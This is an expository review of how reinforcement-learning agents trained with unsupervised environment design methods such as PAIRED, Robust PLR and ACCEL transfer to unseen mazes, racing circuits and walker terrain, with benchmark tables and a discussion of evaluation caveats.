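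The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which intervention has taken place. This makes the first result more general, because an agent that copes without the information could also cope with it by ignoring it. But the assumption is a serious restriction for transfer, because working out a new policy from a causal model requires knowing what has changed, and an agent in an unfamiliar maze has only its observations to go on. The theorem further assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its payoff. That fits classification and prediction, but in a maze every move changes where the agent is and what it sees next. Richens and Everitt expect their results to extend to such tasks, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

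Even if all the premises held, the result would show that the agent's policy contains enough information for an observer to extract a causal model by watching the agent under enough interventions. It doesn't follow that the agent's network uses such a model in new situations, or that it can compute a new policy from one without further training.

The theorem is more useful for finding limits on transfer. If two causal models fit the training data equally well but require different behaviour after some change, no training method can make the agent reliable under that change. Richens and Everitt give the example of a classifier that learns from features and labels. Without further assumptions, it can't tell from the data whether the features cause the labels or the labels cause the features, and the right response to some shifts depends on which is true.

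The same thing can happen in a maze. Suppose that, in every level of Θ, a lamp beside a door is lit exactly when the door is unlocked. The lamp may only indicate whether the door is unlocked, or its circuit may hold the lock open. The agent's training experience is the same either way. Suppose someone then switches off the lamp beside an unlocked door, and the agent has time to try only one route, either the door or a detour that leads to the goal only when the door is locked. The door still opens if the lamp was only an indicator, but if its circuit held the lock open, the door is now locked and the agent needs the detour. An agent that tries the door with probability q succeeds with probability q in the first case and 1 − q in the second, so in at least one of them it fails at least half the time. A better adversary wouldn't help, because no level in Θ distinguishes the two cases.

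## In what ways can a test environment lie outside the training space?

Minimax regret constrains an agent only on the levels in Θ, so what a test result means depends on where the test level lies relative to Θ. Researchers have tested agents in mazes that the training generator could have produced, on racetracks that it could not, and in simulators with altered friction. They have often called very different cases "out-of-distribution". It helps to sort the tests by what a designer would have to change to bring the test level into Θ.

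### Four grades of novelty

At grade 1, Θ already contains the level, so the designer doesn't have to change anything. Random sampling almost never produces the level, but an adversary can build it deliberately. One example is Four Rooms, from the experiments of Dennis and colleagues. Two walls crossing in the middle of the 13 by 13 interior would cover 25 tiles. A one-tile gap in each of the four arms leaves 21 blocks, well under the limit of 50. There are about 3 × 10^26 ways to place 21 blocks on 169 tiles, and only 1,296 of them form this cross with its four gaps.

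At grade 2, the designer has to raise a limit. The test level has the same pieces as the training levels, put together in the same way, but some quantity exceeds its training range. A maze might have more blocks than the generator can place, or a larger grid. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, the paper that introduced ACCEL, agents trained on grids of 15 by 15 tiles and then faced mazes of 51 by 51 and 101 by 101. The number of blocks varied during training, so the agents had some chance to learn to cope with more or fewer of them, but the grid size never changed.

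At grade 3, no setting of the existing parameters produces the structure of the test level, so the designer has to write a different generator. The usual example comes from Jiang and colleagues, whose training tracks are Bézier curves, smooth loops shaped by 12 control points. Their test set copies 20 Formula 1 circuits, which 12 points cannot reproduce. The car and the road are the same as in training.

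A designer might approximate a Formula 1 circuit by raising the limit of 12, so the distinction between a stretched limit and a new structure depends partly on how one describes the generator. Testing the two-legged walker on a staircase is a clearer example of a new structure. In one version of this task, the parameters control stump height, pit width and ground roughness, and increasing any of them does not produce a staircase.

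A grade 4 test changes something that was never a parameter, so the designer has to change the simulator or the task. In the hopper experiment of Dennis and colleagues, the parameters were extra torques on the joints, and the tests changed the hopper's mass and friction. The adversary receives only the time step as input, so it cannot use its torques to imitate friction, which depends on how the foot moves against the ground. A test that added a door to the maze or a second agent would also be grade 4.

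A test environment can also lie outside the training space because its goal is new. If the reward moves from the green square the agent was trained to reach to some other object, and nothing in the agent's observations indicates the change, even a very skilled agent will head for the green square. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that when the reward varies, a single policy often needs some indication of the current goal to solve every level.

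### Where the standard tests fall

A maze on the training grid lies in Θ if it has few enough blocks, and the limit differs from paper to paper. Jiang and colleagues lowered PAIRED's limit of 50 to 25 for their main experiments, although a general description in their appendix still gives 50. They found that with 50 blocks, even random mazes had enough structure to train agents that solved most of the test mazes. In the ACCEL paper, the random generator places between 0 and 60 blocks, and ACCEL's edits can add more.

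The papers show their test mazes as pictures, but block counts can be estimated from geometry for layouts that fill the 13 by 13 interior. A four-by-four grid of rooms needs 45 blocks if every two neighbouring rooms share a one-tile doorway, and 54 if there are only just enough doorways to connect all the rooms. A maze with one-tile corridors and no loops has 49 open cells joined by 48 openings, which leaves 72 tiles for walls. This count applies both to a spiral, the layout of the test called Labyrinth, and to a branching maze full of dead ends, the layout of the test called Maze. Both need more blocks than any of the three limits allows, so if they fill the grid, they lie outside Θ rather than being rare members of it.

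| Training space | Test | How the test differs | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED mazes, up to 50 blocks | Four Rooms | about 21 blocks in a rare arrangement | 1 |
| PAIRED mazes, up to 50 blocks | 50 Blocks | exactly at the limit | 1 |
| PAIRED mazes, up to 50 blocks | 16 Rooms | 45 to 54 blocks | 1 or 2 |
| PAIRED mazes, up to 50 blocks | Labyrinth, Maze | about 72 blocks | 2 |
| Robust PLR mazes, up to 25 blocks | 16 Rooms | 45 to 54 blocks | 2 |
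| Robust PLR mazes, up to 25 blocks | Labyrinth, Maze and their variants | about 72 blocks | 2 |
| ACCEL paper, random mazes of up to 60 blocks | Four Rooms, 16 Rooms | rare arrangements within the limit | 1 |
| ACCEL paper, random mazes of up to 60 blocks | Labyrinth, Maze | about 72 blocks, which ACCEL's edits might reach | 2 |
| ACCEL paper, random mazes of up to 60 blocks | PerfectMaze, 51 × 51 and 101 × 101 | about 1,150 and 4,800 blocks on larger grids | 2 |
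| Walker, eight terrain parameters | Stairs, PitGap, Stump, Roughness | one obstacle at a time, within the training range | 1 |
| Walker, five terrain parameters | Stairs | no parameter for stairs | 3 |
| Racetracks with 12 control points | 20 Formula 1 circuits | shapes that 12 points cannot reproduce | 3 |
| Hopper with extra joint torques | changed mass and friction | physics that was never a parameter | 4 |

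Most of the tests fall into the first two grades, and none of them adds an object, a partner or a goal.

The same test can lie inside one agent's training space and outside another's. A PAIRED adversary can build a maze with 50 blocks if every placement lands on a free tile. With random placement, this happens in about one maze in 6,500, and the average is about 43 blocks. But according to Jiang and colleagues, the domain-randomization agent in the PAIRED paper trained with a limit of 25 blocks, so the 50 Blocks test stretched that parameter beyond the agent's training range. Comparisons between the two agents therefore mix a difference in method with a difference in training space.

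The walker's Stairs test shows the effect of the designer's choice more clearly. In the eight-parameter version, stairs can be up to 5 units high with up to 9 steps, so the test, with a height of 2 and 5 steps, is well inside the training range. The five-parameter version has no stairs, so the same test presents a structure that is new to the agent. The other three obstacle tests use values at or below half the maximum. They are unusual because each presents a single kind of obstacle, whereas training levels usually mix several.

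Researchers can also use a level to tune their method without ever training the agent on it. Jiang and colleagues chose their training settings, such as the number of stored levels, partly by how well agents scored on three mazes (16 Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze) and, for racing, on the Italian, Singapore and German circuits. All six also appear in their final results, and the ACCEL paper reused the three mazes for both purposes. Tuning on Labyrinth favours settings that happen to suit it, even though the agent doesn't learn the route through it. Dennis and colleagues tuned on levels separate from their final tests, using a different maze and labyrinth, a nine-room layout, and mazes with 5 and 40 blocks.

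### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

In the strict sense, a level is out-of-distribution if training could never have produced it. Jiang and colleagues use this sense when they call the Formula 1 circuits "strictly out-of-distribution". In a looser sense, the test levels only have to come from a different distribution than the training levels, so a single hand-picked maze qualifies even if the training generator could have produced it. Kirk and colleagues use this looser definition, which is legitimate but also covers tests that lie inside Θ.

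In the maze experiments, "out-of-distribution" means at most that a level is rare in training or that a parameter goes beyond its training range. Dennis and colleagues apply the term to 50 Blocks, which is at their adversary's limit, because its number of blocks differs from what the agents experienced in training. That can be true even though Θ allows the maze. Jiang and colleagues apply it to all their test mazes, both with the limit of 25 blocks and in a second set of experiments with a limit of 50, where 16 Rooms may well fall inside the space. Dennis and colleagues call Four Rooms within-distribution, but the ACCEL paper counts human-designed mazes, including Four Rooms, as out-of-distribution.

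The ACCEL paper also has a small experiment with lava on a 7 by 7 grid, where it calls levels "in-distribution" only if training can sample them directly. Four Rooms would meet that definition. LavaCrossing, the experiment's out-of-distribution test, probably would too. It is a room with a single strip of lava and one gap in the strip. In MiniGrid, the software it comes from, its 9 by 9 grid includes the border, so the interior is 7 by 7, as in training. The strip needs far fewer than the 20 lava tiles that the generator may place.

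### What stays the same

In nearly all these tests, the type of observation, the actions, the reward rule and the physics are the same as in training. Only the hopper tests change the physics. The maze agent keeps its small field of view and can turn left, turn right or go forward. The racing agent sees the car from above in a 96-by-96-pixel colour image and controls steering, gas and brake. A full lap of any track, whatever its length, is worth 1,000 points, minus 0.1 for each time step. The walker has 24 sensor readings and four motors on every terrain.

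Time limits can be longer in test environments than in training. Training mazes allow 250 steps, while the 51 by 51 mazes allow more than 5,000. Training tracks allow 1,000 steps, while the Formula 1 circuits allow between 1,500 and 2,500. An agent in a larger maze therefore has to keep track of where it has been over a much longer episode than any it trained on.

Benchmarks outside environment design are similarly narrow. Kirk and colleagues catalogued 55 environments for testing generalization. The starting state, which includes the layout, varied in 42 of them and the observations in 29, but the reward varied in only 20 and the physics in 19. Just one environment varied the physics alone, and none varied the reward alone. Kirk and colleagues explain that it is easier to rearrange objects or repaint a scene than to build a simulator with adjustable physics, and that if the reward varies,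 the designer must decide how the agent will learn the goal.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Kirk and colleagues instead classify tests by comparing the contexts that occur in training with those in the test. A level's context is its description, which plays the same role as θ. They call environment design a controllable-context problem, in which the algorithm may change how often it draws each training context but may not draw from outside the training set.

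Their example has two numbers, friction and gravity. In training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies over the same range while friction stays at 1. A test with friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is interpolation. A test with both at 0.5 is combinatorial interpolation, because each value occurred in training but never together with the other. A test with friction 0.2 is extrapolation. (The survey also defines combinatorial interpolation by the convex hull of the training set, the smallest region without dents that contains it. The two definitions disagree, since the point with both values at 0.5 lies outside that hull.)

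This scheme counts Four Rooms as plain interpolation because it considers only whether training allows a context, not how often that context occurs. In practice the test is closer to combinatorial interpolation, since every tile has been both wall and floor during training and only the combination is new. A random generator would almost never produce an arrangement with a probability of 10^-23, but an adversary can find one as long as the training space allows it.

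The other three grades are all extrapolation. The survey distinguishes ordinal factors, whose values have an order, from cardinal factors, whose values are different kinds. More blocks or a larger grid extends an ordinal factor, while a staircase is a new value of a cardinal factor, the type of obstacle. Following earlier work, Kirk and colleagues rank extrapolation to new kinds as the hardest case, and they expect any extrapolation to be easier if the factor varied widely in training. The ranking does not cover a new partner because the survey leaves out work with several agents, and the actions are fixed in its formal model.

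The four grades measure how far a test departs from what the designer specified, not how difficult it is. Because friction is an ordinal factor, a slight change in it could be easier to handle than a staircase, even though only the friction test requires changing the simulator. Difficulty also varies within a grade. ACCEL's agents solved about half of the 51 by 51 mazes but fewer than a tenth of the 101 by 101 ones. Many tests also combine several changes. The large mazes, for example, increase the grid size, the number of blocks and the episode length all at once. By contrast, *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes tests that extrapolate along one dimension while interpolating along another, which lets a researcher locate the cause of a failure.

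Kirk and colleagues doubt that standard reinforcement learning can extrapolate at all, since nothing trains a policy to respond correctly to values it has never encountered. Partial success in the larger mazes does not necessarily contradict this, because the agent never receives the size of the grid as an input. It receives only a patch of a few tiles, and a patch from a 51 by 51 maze can look exactly like one from a 15 by 15 maze. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues note that random training tracks occasionally contain hairpin turns like those on Formula 1 circuits. A level can therefore lie well outside Θ while most of what the agent sees in it is familiar. When friction changes, by contrast, the scene may look the same as in training, but the agent's actions no longer have the effects it learned to expect.

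## How well do trained agents solve mazes they have never seen?

Mazes are the most common test of zero-shot transfer in UED. Most test layouts are at grades 1 and 2, meaning they are either rare members of Θ or denser and larger versions of its members. Scores rose quickly between 2020 and 2022, but partly because researchers changed the training space and the way they counted successes.

### The first comparison

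Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomization and with an adversary that minimizes the agent's return. They trained five agents with each method, using different random seeds, and gave every agent ten attempts at each test maze. Agents from all three methods did well when only the number of blocks changed, although those trained against the return-minimizing adversary did clearly worse in mazes with 50 blocks. The differences between methods were larger in mazes with long, winding routes.

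| | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Return-minimizing adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% |

These routes were much longer than the ones PAIRED agents usually solved in training, where the shortest path averaged about 15 steps. A one-tile spiral that fills the 13 by 13 interior has a route of 96 steps.

Each percentage comes from 50 attempts, but is weaker evidence than 50 independent attempts would be. Labyrinth and Maze have fixed layouts, so one agent's ten attempts at either one tend to have the same result. PAIRED's nine successes on Maze could all have come from a single agent.

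The zeros for domain randomization also need a caveat, because its agents trained with half of PAIRED's block limit. When Jiang and colleagues later gave both methods 50 blocks, domain randomization did better than PAIRED.

### Selecting from random mazes

In their main experiments, Jiang and colleagues used the lower block limit, 25, for every method. They trained ten agents per method for 250 million time steps and gave each agent 100 attempts at each test maze. The table shows mean returns from their appendix. A success earns at most 1 and a failure earns 0, so the success rate is at least as high as the mean return.

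| | Domain randomization | PAIRED | REPAIRED | PLR | Robust PLR | Robust PLR, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen Rooms | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Sixteen Rooms 2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Large Corridor | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Labyrinth 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
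| Maze 2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| PerfectMaze | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Most of these figures have a standard error of about 0.1, so small differences on a single maze mean little. Agents trained against the return-minimizing adversary, which are not in the table, never scored above 0.1.

Domain randomization did well on rooms and corridors but scored close to zero on Maze and Maze 2, which have branching layouts full of dead ends. Robust PLR draws its levels from the same random generator, so its lead on these mazes comes from choosing among those levels. REPAIRED, which adds a replay memory to PAIRED, doubled PAIRED's average but only matched domain randomization's.

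Robust PLR doesn't learn from fresh levels, so in 250 million steps it makes only about half as many policy updates as PLR. In the last column, where both methods have made the same number of updates, Robust PLR's lead over PLR across all the mazes is statistically significant.

Jiang and colleagues also compared their results with the scores Dennis and colleagues published in 2020 after training PAIRED for 3 billion steps. Both versions of PLR passed those scores well before 250 million steps, even though PLR's training mazes had at most half as many blocks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that regret in these mazes may depend on only a few layout features. If so, a quick search through random levels can keep up with a changing agent better than a network that slowly learns to build levels.

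### ACCEL and much larger mazes

The next large improvement came in 2022 from ACCEL, a method that edits stored levels. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder and colleagues trained five agents per method and tested each agent 100 times on each of twelve mazes. The random generator could now place up to 60 blocks. The average solved rate was 62% for domain randomization and 71% for Robust PLR. ACCEL reached 90% starting from empty rooms and 88% starting from random mazes.

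ACCEL's gain over Robust PLR was largest on Labyrinth, where Robust PLR succeeded in 55% of attempts and the two versions of ACCEL succeeded in 86% and 97%. On Maze, the version of ACCEL that started from random levels did no better than Robust PLR.

A further experiment suggests that editing was responsible for ACCEL's advantage. Parker-Holder and colleagues replaced each edited level with a new random one, keeping the number of candidate levels the same. After 10,000 updates, agents trained this way succeeded in 58% of attempts, compared with 79% for ACCEL. Training a network to choose the edits gave 74%, so ACCEL's random edits worked at least as well as learned ones.

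The agents from the main experiment, trained on grids of 15 by 15, then attempted mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, with a different random layout for each attempt. ACCEL's agents solved 53% of these, Robust PLR's solved 25%, and the other methods failed. In mazes of 101 by 101 tiles, the two versions of ACCEL solved 8% and 7%, while Robust PLR and domain randomization each solved 4%.

### How much did the counting matter?

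ACCEL's averages on the twelve standard mazes are probably too high. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) noted that Parker-Holder and colleagues ran test episodes in several parallel processes, which overrepresents short episodes. Successful episodes are usually shorter, because an agent that fails wanders until time runs out.

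In an extreme case, 20 copies of an agent enter a maze together. Ten reach the goal after 50 steps, and the other ten are still searching when the episode ends at step 250. A researcher who counts only the first ten episodes to finish records a solved rate of 100%, although the true rate is 50%.

Mediratta and colleagues ran their test episodes one after another and measured an average of 61% for ACCEL, down from about 90%. They also trained new agents, so the change in counting may not explain the whole drop.

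Even a correct average can misrepresent the typical agent. On Maze, the five new ACCEL agents averaged 79%, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. That is nearly the largest spread possible for five scores between 0 and 100% with this average. It implies that about four agents solved the maze almost every time and the fifth almost never did. A higher average can therefore mean that more training runs produce a good agent, rather than that every agent is a little better.

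### Repairing PAIRED

Mediratta and colleagues mainly wanted to find out why PAIRED had fallen behind, and they found that its adversary stopped exploring. The adversary chooses one of 169 tiles at each step, and during training its probabilities became concentrated on a small set of them. In the experiments with up to 60 blocks, its mazes became sparser as training went on, although denser mazes would have prepared the agent better for the tests.

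The first remedy was an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions. It is zero if the adversary always picks the same tile and highest if all 169 tiles are equally likely. The bonus adds a small multiple of the entropy to what the network maximizes, so that the adversary keeps trying different designs. The protagonist and antagonist also receive a bonus.

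The second remedy was behavioural cloning, in which one agent learns to imitate another. PAIRED's adversary looks for levels that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't, so the antagonist can demonstrate how to solve them. Mediratta and colleagues added a penalty that grows as the protagonist's action probabilities move away from the antagonist's. In a second version, the two agents imitate each other.

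They tested these changes in two training spaces, one with a limit of 25 blocks and one with a limit that varied between 0 and 60. The table gives average solved rates on the same twelve test mazes, with five agents per method.

| | 25 blocks | 0 to 60 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% | 21% |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 45% | 52% |
| PAIRED with one-way imitation | 18% | 49% |
| PAIRED with mutual imitation | 18% | 11% |
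| PAIRED with bonus and one-way imitation | 59% | 47% |
| PAIRED with bonus and mutual imitation | 39% | 45% |
| Replay method for comparison | 64% (Robust PLR) | 61% (ACCEL) |

The entropy bonus helped in both spaces. Imitation was less reliable. With 25 blocks, one-way imitation made PAIRED worse on its own but better when combined with the bonus. With up to 60 blocks, it helped on its own but hurt when combined with the bonus.

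The results for agents trained with at most 25 blocks are the clearest evidence of transfer from sparse mazes to dense ones. Labyrinth and Maze need about 72 blocks if they fill the grid, nearly three times the training limit. The best repaired version of PAIRED solved 77% of attempts at Labyrinth and 26% at Maze, compared with 66% and 40% for Robust PLR. The original PAIRED solved 27% of attempts at Labyrinth and none at Maze.

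Dennis and colleagues had found that an entropy coefficient of 0.1 worked best for PAIRED's adversary in their transfer experiments. The version of PAIRED in Jiang and colleagues' code, which Mediratta and colleagues used as their baseline, had a coefficient of zero. The entropy bonus in the repair therefore restored part of the original setup, and its absence may partly explain PAIRED's low scores in the 2021 comparison.

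### Maze scores in 2025 and 2026

Maze suites of this kind were still a standard benchmark in 2025, but the comparison had shifted towards how quickly a method trains a good agent. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) modified how ACCEL scores levels and tested the result on twelve held-out mazes. After 10,000 updates, its average solved rate was 22% higher than ACCEL's in relative terms (for example, 61% rather than 50%). This matched or exceeded the rates that competing methods reached after 20,000 updates, and training took about 14 hours, compared with 27 for ACCEL's longer run.

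Cho and colleagues reported results for their own method at 10,000 updates because, in a much longer trial run, both methods' scores oscillated after converging. A ranking can therefore depend on when researchers stop training.

Small differences between methods on these mazes have also become harder to interpret. In 2024, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues found that practical estimates of an agent's regret track its success rate instead. In some re-evaluations, the leading methods score about the same on held-out mazes. Research from 2026, including *COvolve* and work by Mead and colleagues, has moved to less restricted environments.

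A short conventional program that keeps a map and backtracks from dead ends would find the goal in any of these mazes, given enough steps, so these scores don't indicate how well AI can solve mazes in general. The experiments are interesting because the agents weren't given such a procedure and had to learn to search from a reward for reaching the goal, in training mazes that mostly looked quite different from the test mazes.

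### Familiar views in unfamiliar mazes

The agent's small field of view explains part of this transfer, because patches of an unfamiliar maze can look like patches the agent saw in training. Dennis and colleagues note that PAIRED's training levels resemble a real maze when viewed from inside, even though nobody gave the adversary a description of a maze. They also cite earlier work in which a restricted view improved generalization in gridworlds.

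How often a useful pattern occurs depends heavily on the number of blocks. One such pattern is a three-tile stretch of corridor with blocks along both sides that doesn't use the outer wall. By a simple count, it occurs about once in every 1,500 mazes when the generator makes 25 random placements, and about once in every 40 when it makes 50. This may be why raising the limit to 50 helped domain randomization so much.

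The same view can require different actions in different mazes, so recognizing familiar views is not enough to solve a new one. Parker-Holder and colleagues show three mazes that ACCEL produced by editing a single ancestor. The agent's first view is similar in all three, but the goal lies in a different direction or a block closes off one of the routes. An agent that memorized a single response to that view would fail in at least one of the mazes. To solve all three, an agent has to explore and change course when it finds a route blocked.

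An experiment in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) also suggests that recognizing local patterns is not the whole explanation. The adversary could blindfold the agent by replacing its observations with zeros. Robust PLR, using exact regret rather than an estimate, trained the agent almost entirely on blindfolded levels. Regret stays high on these levels because an agent that can't see the maze can't match the best policy for it, however long it trains.

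The resulting agents still solved many of the test mazes, though fewer than agents trained with the paper's new method. Perhaps the few levels without a blindfold taught them enough, or blindfolded training taught them some general way of moving through a maze that doesn't rely on recognizing what is ahead.

### Following the wall

Jiang and colleagues observed that their Robust PLR agent solved mazes by approximately following the right-hand rule, which means keeping a wall on its right. Parker-Holder and colleagues observed that successful agents in the large mazes roughly followed the left-hand rule.

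A person can follow the right-hand rule by keeping their right hand on the wall as they walk. At every junction, they turn right if they can, go straight if they can't, and turn left if both ways are blocked. At a dead end, they turn back. The rule requires no map or memory of the route. It uses only the tiles next to the walker, so it works the same way on a 15 by 15 grid as on a 101 by 101 grid.

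The rule always finds the goal in a maze of one-tile corridors without loops. All the walls in such a maze connect to the outer wall, so the walker passes through every corridor once in each direction before returning to the start. Parker-Holder and colleagues call these single-component mazes, and their large test mazes are of this type.

A 51 by 51 maze of this kind has 1,249 open tiles. A complete tour takes 2,496 steps forward and, in a typical layout, about 1,200 more to turn. That is well within the time limit of more than 5,000 steps, so an agent that followed the rule exactly would solve every such maze. ACCEL's agents solved 53%, so they either followed it imperfectly or didn't always use it. The tour of a 101 by 101 maze is four times as long, which gives the agent many more chances to lose track of the wall or start repeating itself.

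Wall-following can fail when some of the walls form an island, a group of blocks not connected to the outer wall. Suppose the goal is inside a chamber in the middle of the grid, with a doorway and open floor all around it. An agent that follows the outer wall circles the grid and returns to where it began without touching the chamber. If the agent starts beside another island, it circles that island forever.

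This can happen in an ordinary layout, such as a four-by-four grid of rooms where every pair of neighbours shares a doorway. The doorways cut the inner walls into nine separate crosses, so an agent that follows the outer wall visits the twelve rooms around the edge but never enters the four in the middle.

Agents can also miss goals in open space. Mediratta and colleagues describe an agent that sees 7 by 7 tiles, covering its own position and the area in front of it. If this agent walks around the edge of an empty 13 by 13 room, it can see only three tiles towards the centre, so it never sees a goal in the middle 25 tiles.

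The trained agents must do more than follow walls, because random training mazes are full of open floor and single blocks that a strict wall-follower would circle endlessly. Their recurrent networks carry information from one step to the next, which could help them detect that they are going in circles and try another direction. They still seem to do worse in rooms than in corridors. In Mediratta and colleagues' tests, Robust PLR solved 66% of attempts at Labyrinth and 51% at Four Rooms, while ACCEL solved 73% and 51%. The agents' reliance on walls could explain this gap, but so could other differences between Labyrinth and Four Rooms.

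## How well do they handle new racing tracks and new terrain?

An agent in a maze has to find a goal it usually can't see. In driving and walking tasks, the way forward is obvious and the hard part is moving well. These tasks also reward the agent for every bit of progress, while a maze rewards it only for reaching the goal. The racing experiment is the clearest early test outside Θ, because no setting of the training parameters can produce the test circuits.

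### From random loops to Formula 1 circuits

Jiang and colleagues based their racing experiment on CarRacing, a driving game. Domain randomization picks the 12 control points of each training track at random, while PAIRED's adversary places them one at a time on a coarse grid.

Each method produced ten agents. Each agent trained for 40 million simulation steps, making 5 million decisions and holding each one for eight steps. It then attempted each of 20 Formula 1 circuits ten times. The table gives mean returns for all 20 and for four individual circuits.

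| | Domain randomization | PAIRED | REPAIRED | PLR | Robust PLR | AttentionAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 20 circuits | 341 | 19 | 293 | 408 | 534 | 477 |
| Mexico | 458 | 67 | 415 | 561 | 712 | 580 |
| Monaco | 268 | −28 | 256 | 360 | 486 | 835 |
| China | 115 | −101 | 7 | 84 | 228 | 344 |
| United States | 263 | −119 | 120 | 243 | 381 | −192 |

A full lap earns 1,000 points, and a car that doesn't finish loses 0.1 per step until time runs out. The time limits average 1,950 steps, so an unfinished attempt loses about 195 points. Robust PLR's mean score was 534, so its cars covered at most about 73% of a circuit on average. By the same calculation, cars trained with domain randomization covered at most 54%, and those trained with PAIRED at most 21%.

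Domain randomization did moderately well because random loops, like real circuits, have occasional hairpins and stretches of road that run side by side. Robust PLR selects the loops with high estimated regret, so its agents practise these features more often. It beat domain randomization on all 20 circuits. It also beat ordinary PLR by 126 points on average, although its agents learned from only half their driving.

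In this experiment, robust PLR estimated regret by comparing the agent's return with the return its value function had predicted, counting only the moments when the agent did better than predicted. A car that covers a third of a track collects hundreds of points, so even a failed lap can produce a useful regret estimate. By this measure, an agent that never reaches the goal in a maze never does better than predicted.

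Jiang and colleagues used three of the circuits for tuning. On the other 17, robust PLR averages about 525 and domain randomization about 340, almost the same gap as on the full set, so the tuning circuits don't explain robust PLR's advantage.

AttentionAgent, the last column of the table, was the strongest published CarRacing agent at the time. Its network uses self-attention, which weighs different parts of an image against one another. Jiang and colleagues tested a single copy released by its developers, which had been trained for 8.2 billion steps with a population of 256 agents. They report that robust PLR beat it with less than 0.25% as many steps. That figure appears to count only the steps that robust PLR's agents learned from; counting all 40 million gives about 0.5%.

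Robust PLR beat AttentionAgent overall because it was more consistent. AttentionAgent scored higher on ten of the 20 circuits, often by a wide margin, but it scored −192 on the United States circuit, where a car that never moves scores −200. Jiang and colleagues credit the curriculum alone for robust PLR's win, but the comparison can't establish that because the two agents also differ in their networks and training algorithms. Domain randomization is the better control because it used the same network as robust PLR, and it scored 193 points lower.

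### Why PAIRED's tracks became simpler

PAIRED rewards its adversary with the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's, and this gap can be larger on an easy track than on a difficult one. Suppose the antagonist scores 800 on a gentle oval and the protagonist scores 100, while on a twisting track they score 400 and 50. The adversary's reward is then 700 for the oval and 350 for the twisting track, so it builds ovals.

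In the racing experiment, Jiang and colleagues found that the adversary kept exploiting the antagonist's lead, the tracks gradually became simpler, and the protagonist ended up driving badly even on the original game's easy tracks. In theory, the protagonist should have learned to drive ovals, which would have forced the adversary to find harder tracks.

REPAIRED restored much of the tracks' complexity and raised the mean return from 19 to 293, but it still scored below domain randomization on 19 of the 20 circuits. PAIRED, REPAIRED and robust PLR all aim for a minimax-regret policy, so the large differences between their scores must come from how training went in practice.

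A learned adversary can nevertheless work on this task. Mediratta and colleagues raised PAIRED's mean from 26 to 641, compared with 531 for robust PLR, by adding a strong entropy bonus and having the two agents imitate each other. *Diversity Induced Environment Design via Self-Play* (2023) reports that its learned adversary, which stores a varied set of levels, avoided PAIRED's collapse on some of the circuits.

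### A two-legged walker on rough ground

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* tested ACCEL on a simulated two-legged walker. The simulator generates each terrain from eight numbers: the minimum and maximum stump height, stair height and pit width, plus the number of steps in a staircase and the roughness of the ground. It draws each obstacle's size from these ranges, so the same numbers can produce many terrains.

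ACCEL started from almost flat ground, with stumps no higher than 0.4 units. Each edit slightly raised or lowered one randomly chosen parameter, with a step of 0.2 units for stump height. Reaching the 2-unit stumps of the Stump test took at least eight upward edits.

The researchers trained ten agents with each method for 30,000 policy updates (1 to 2 billion steps) and gave each agent 100 attempts at each test. Hardcore is a standard course that mixes obstacles, and a mean return of 300 counts as solving it. ALP-GMM is an earlier curriculum method that favours terrain on which the agent's return is changing quickly.

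| Test | PAIRED | Domain randomization | ALP-GMM | Robust PLR | ACCEL, random start | ACCEL, easy start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 207 | 262 | 302 | 304 | 317 | 318 |
| Hardcore | −47 | 24 | 30 | 83 | 163 | 236 |
| Roughness | −5 | 52 | 45 | 127 | 212 | 249 |
| Stump | −76 | −5 | −22 | 8 | 45 | 189 |
| PitGap | −68 | 11 | 99 | 46 | 50 | 133 |
| Stairs | −27 | 23 | 22 | 48 | 59 | 92 |
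| Mean | −3 | 61 | 79 | 103 | 141 | 203 |

The four tests that each isolate one obstacle all lie inside the training ranges, so these scores mostly measure how well agents learned Θ. Many of the agents had learned little. Agents lose 100 points for falling, and most random terrain is too hard for a beginner, so Parker-Holder and colleagues suspect that many agents learned to stay upright instead of trying to walk. Starting on easy terrain avoids this problem, which may be why it added 62 points to ACCEL's mean.

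ACCEL's agents also did about as well on Hardcore as an agent trained only on Hardcore, scoring 236 to its 239. That agent had the same network and learning algorithm and trained for 1 billion steps. ACCEL's agents had about twice as much experience, but they could also handle the other terrains. The researchers had used Hardcore to tune the basic learning algorithm, so it is not a completely held-out test.

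### Stairs that were never in training

A second set of agents was trained on POET's five-parameter terrain, which has no stairs. After 50,000 updates, ACCEL's agents succeeded in 73% of attempts on Roughness, 65% on Hardcore, 61% on PitGap, 44% on Stump and 12% on Stairs. On Stairs, Robust PLR's agents succeeded in 2% of attempts and ALP-GMM's in 1%.

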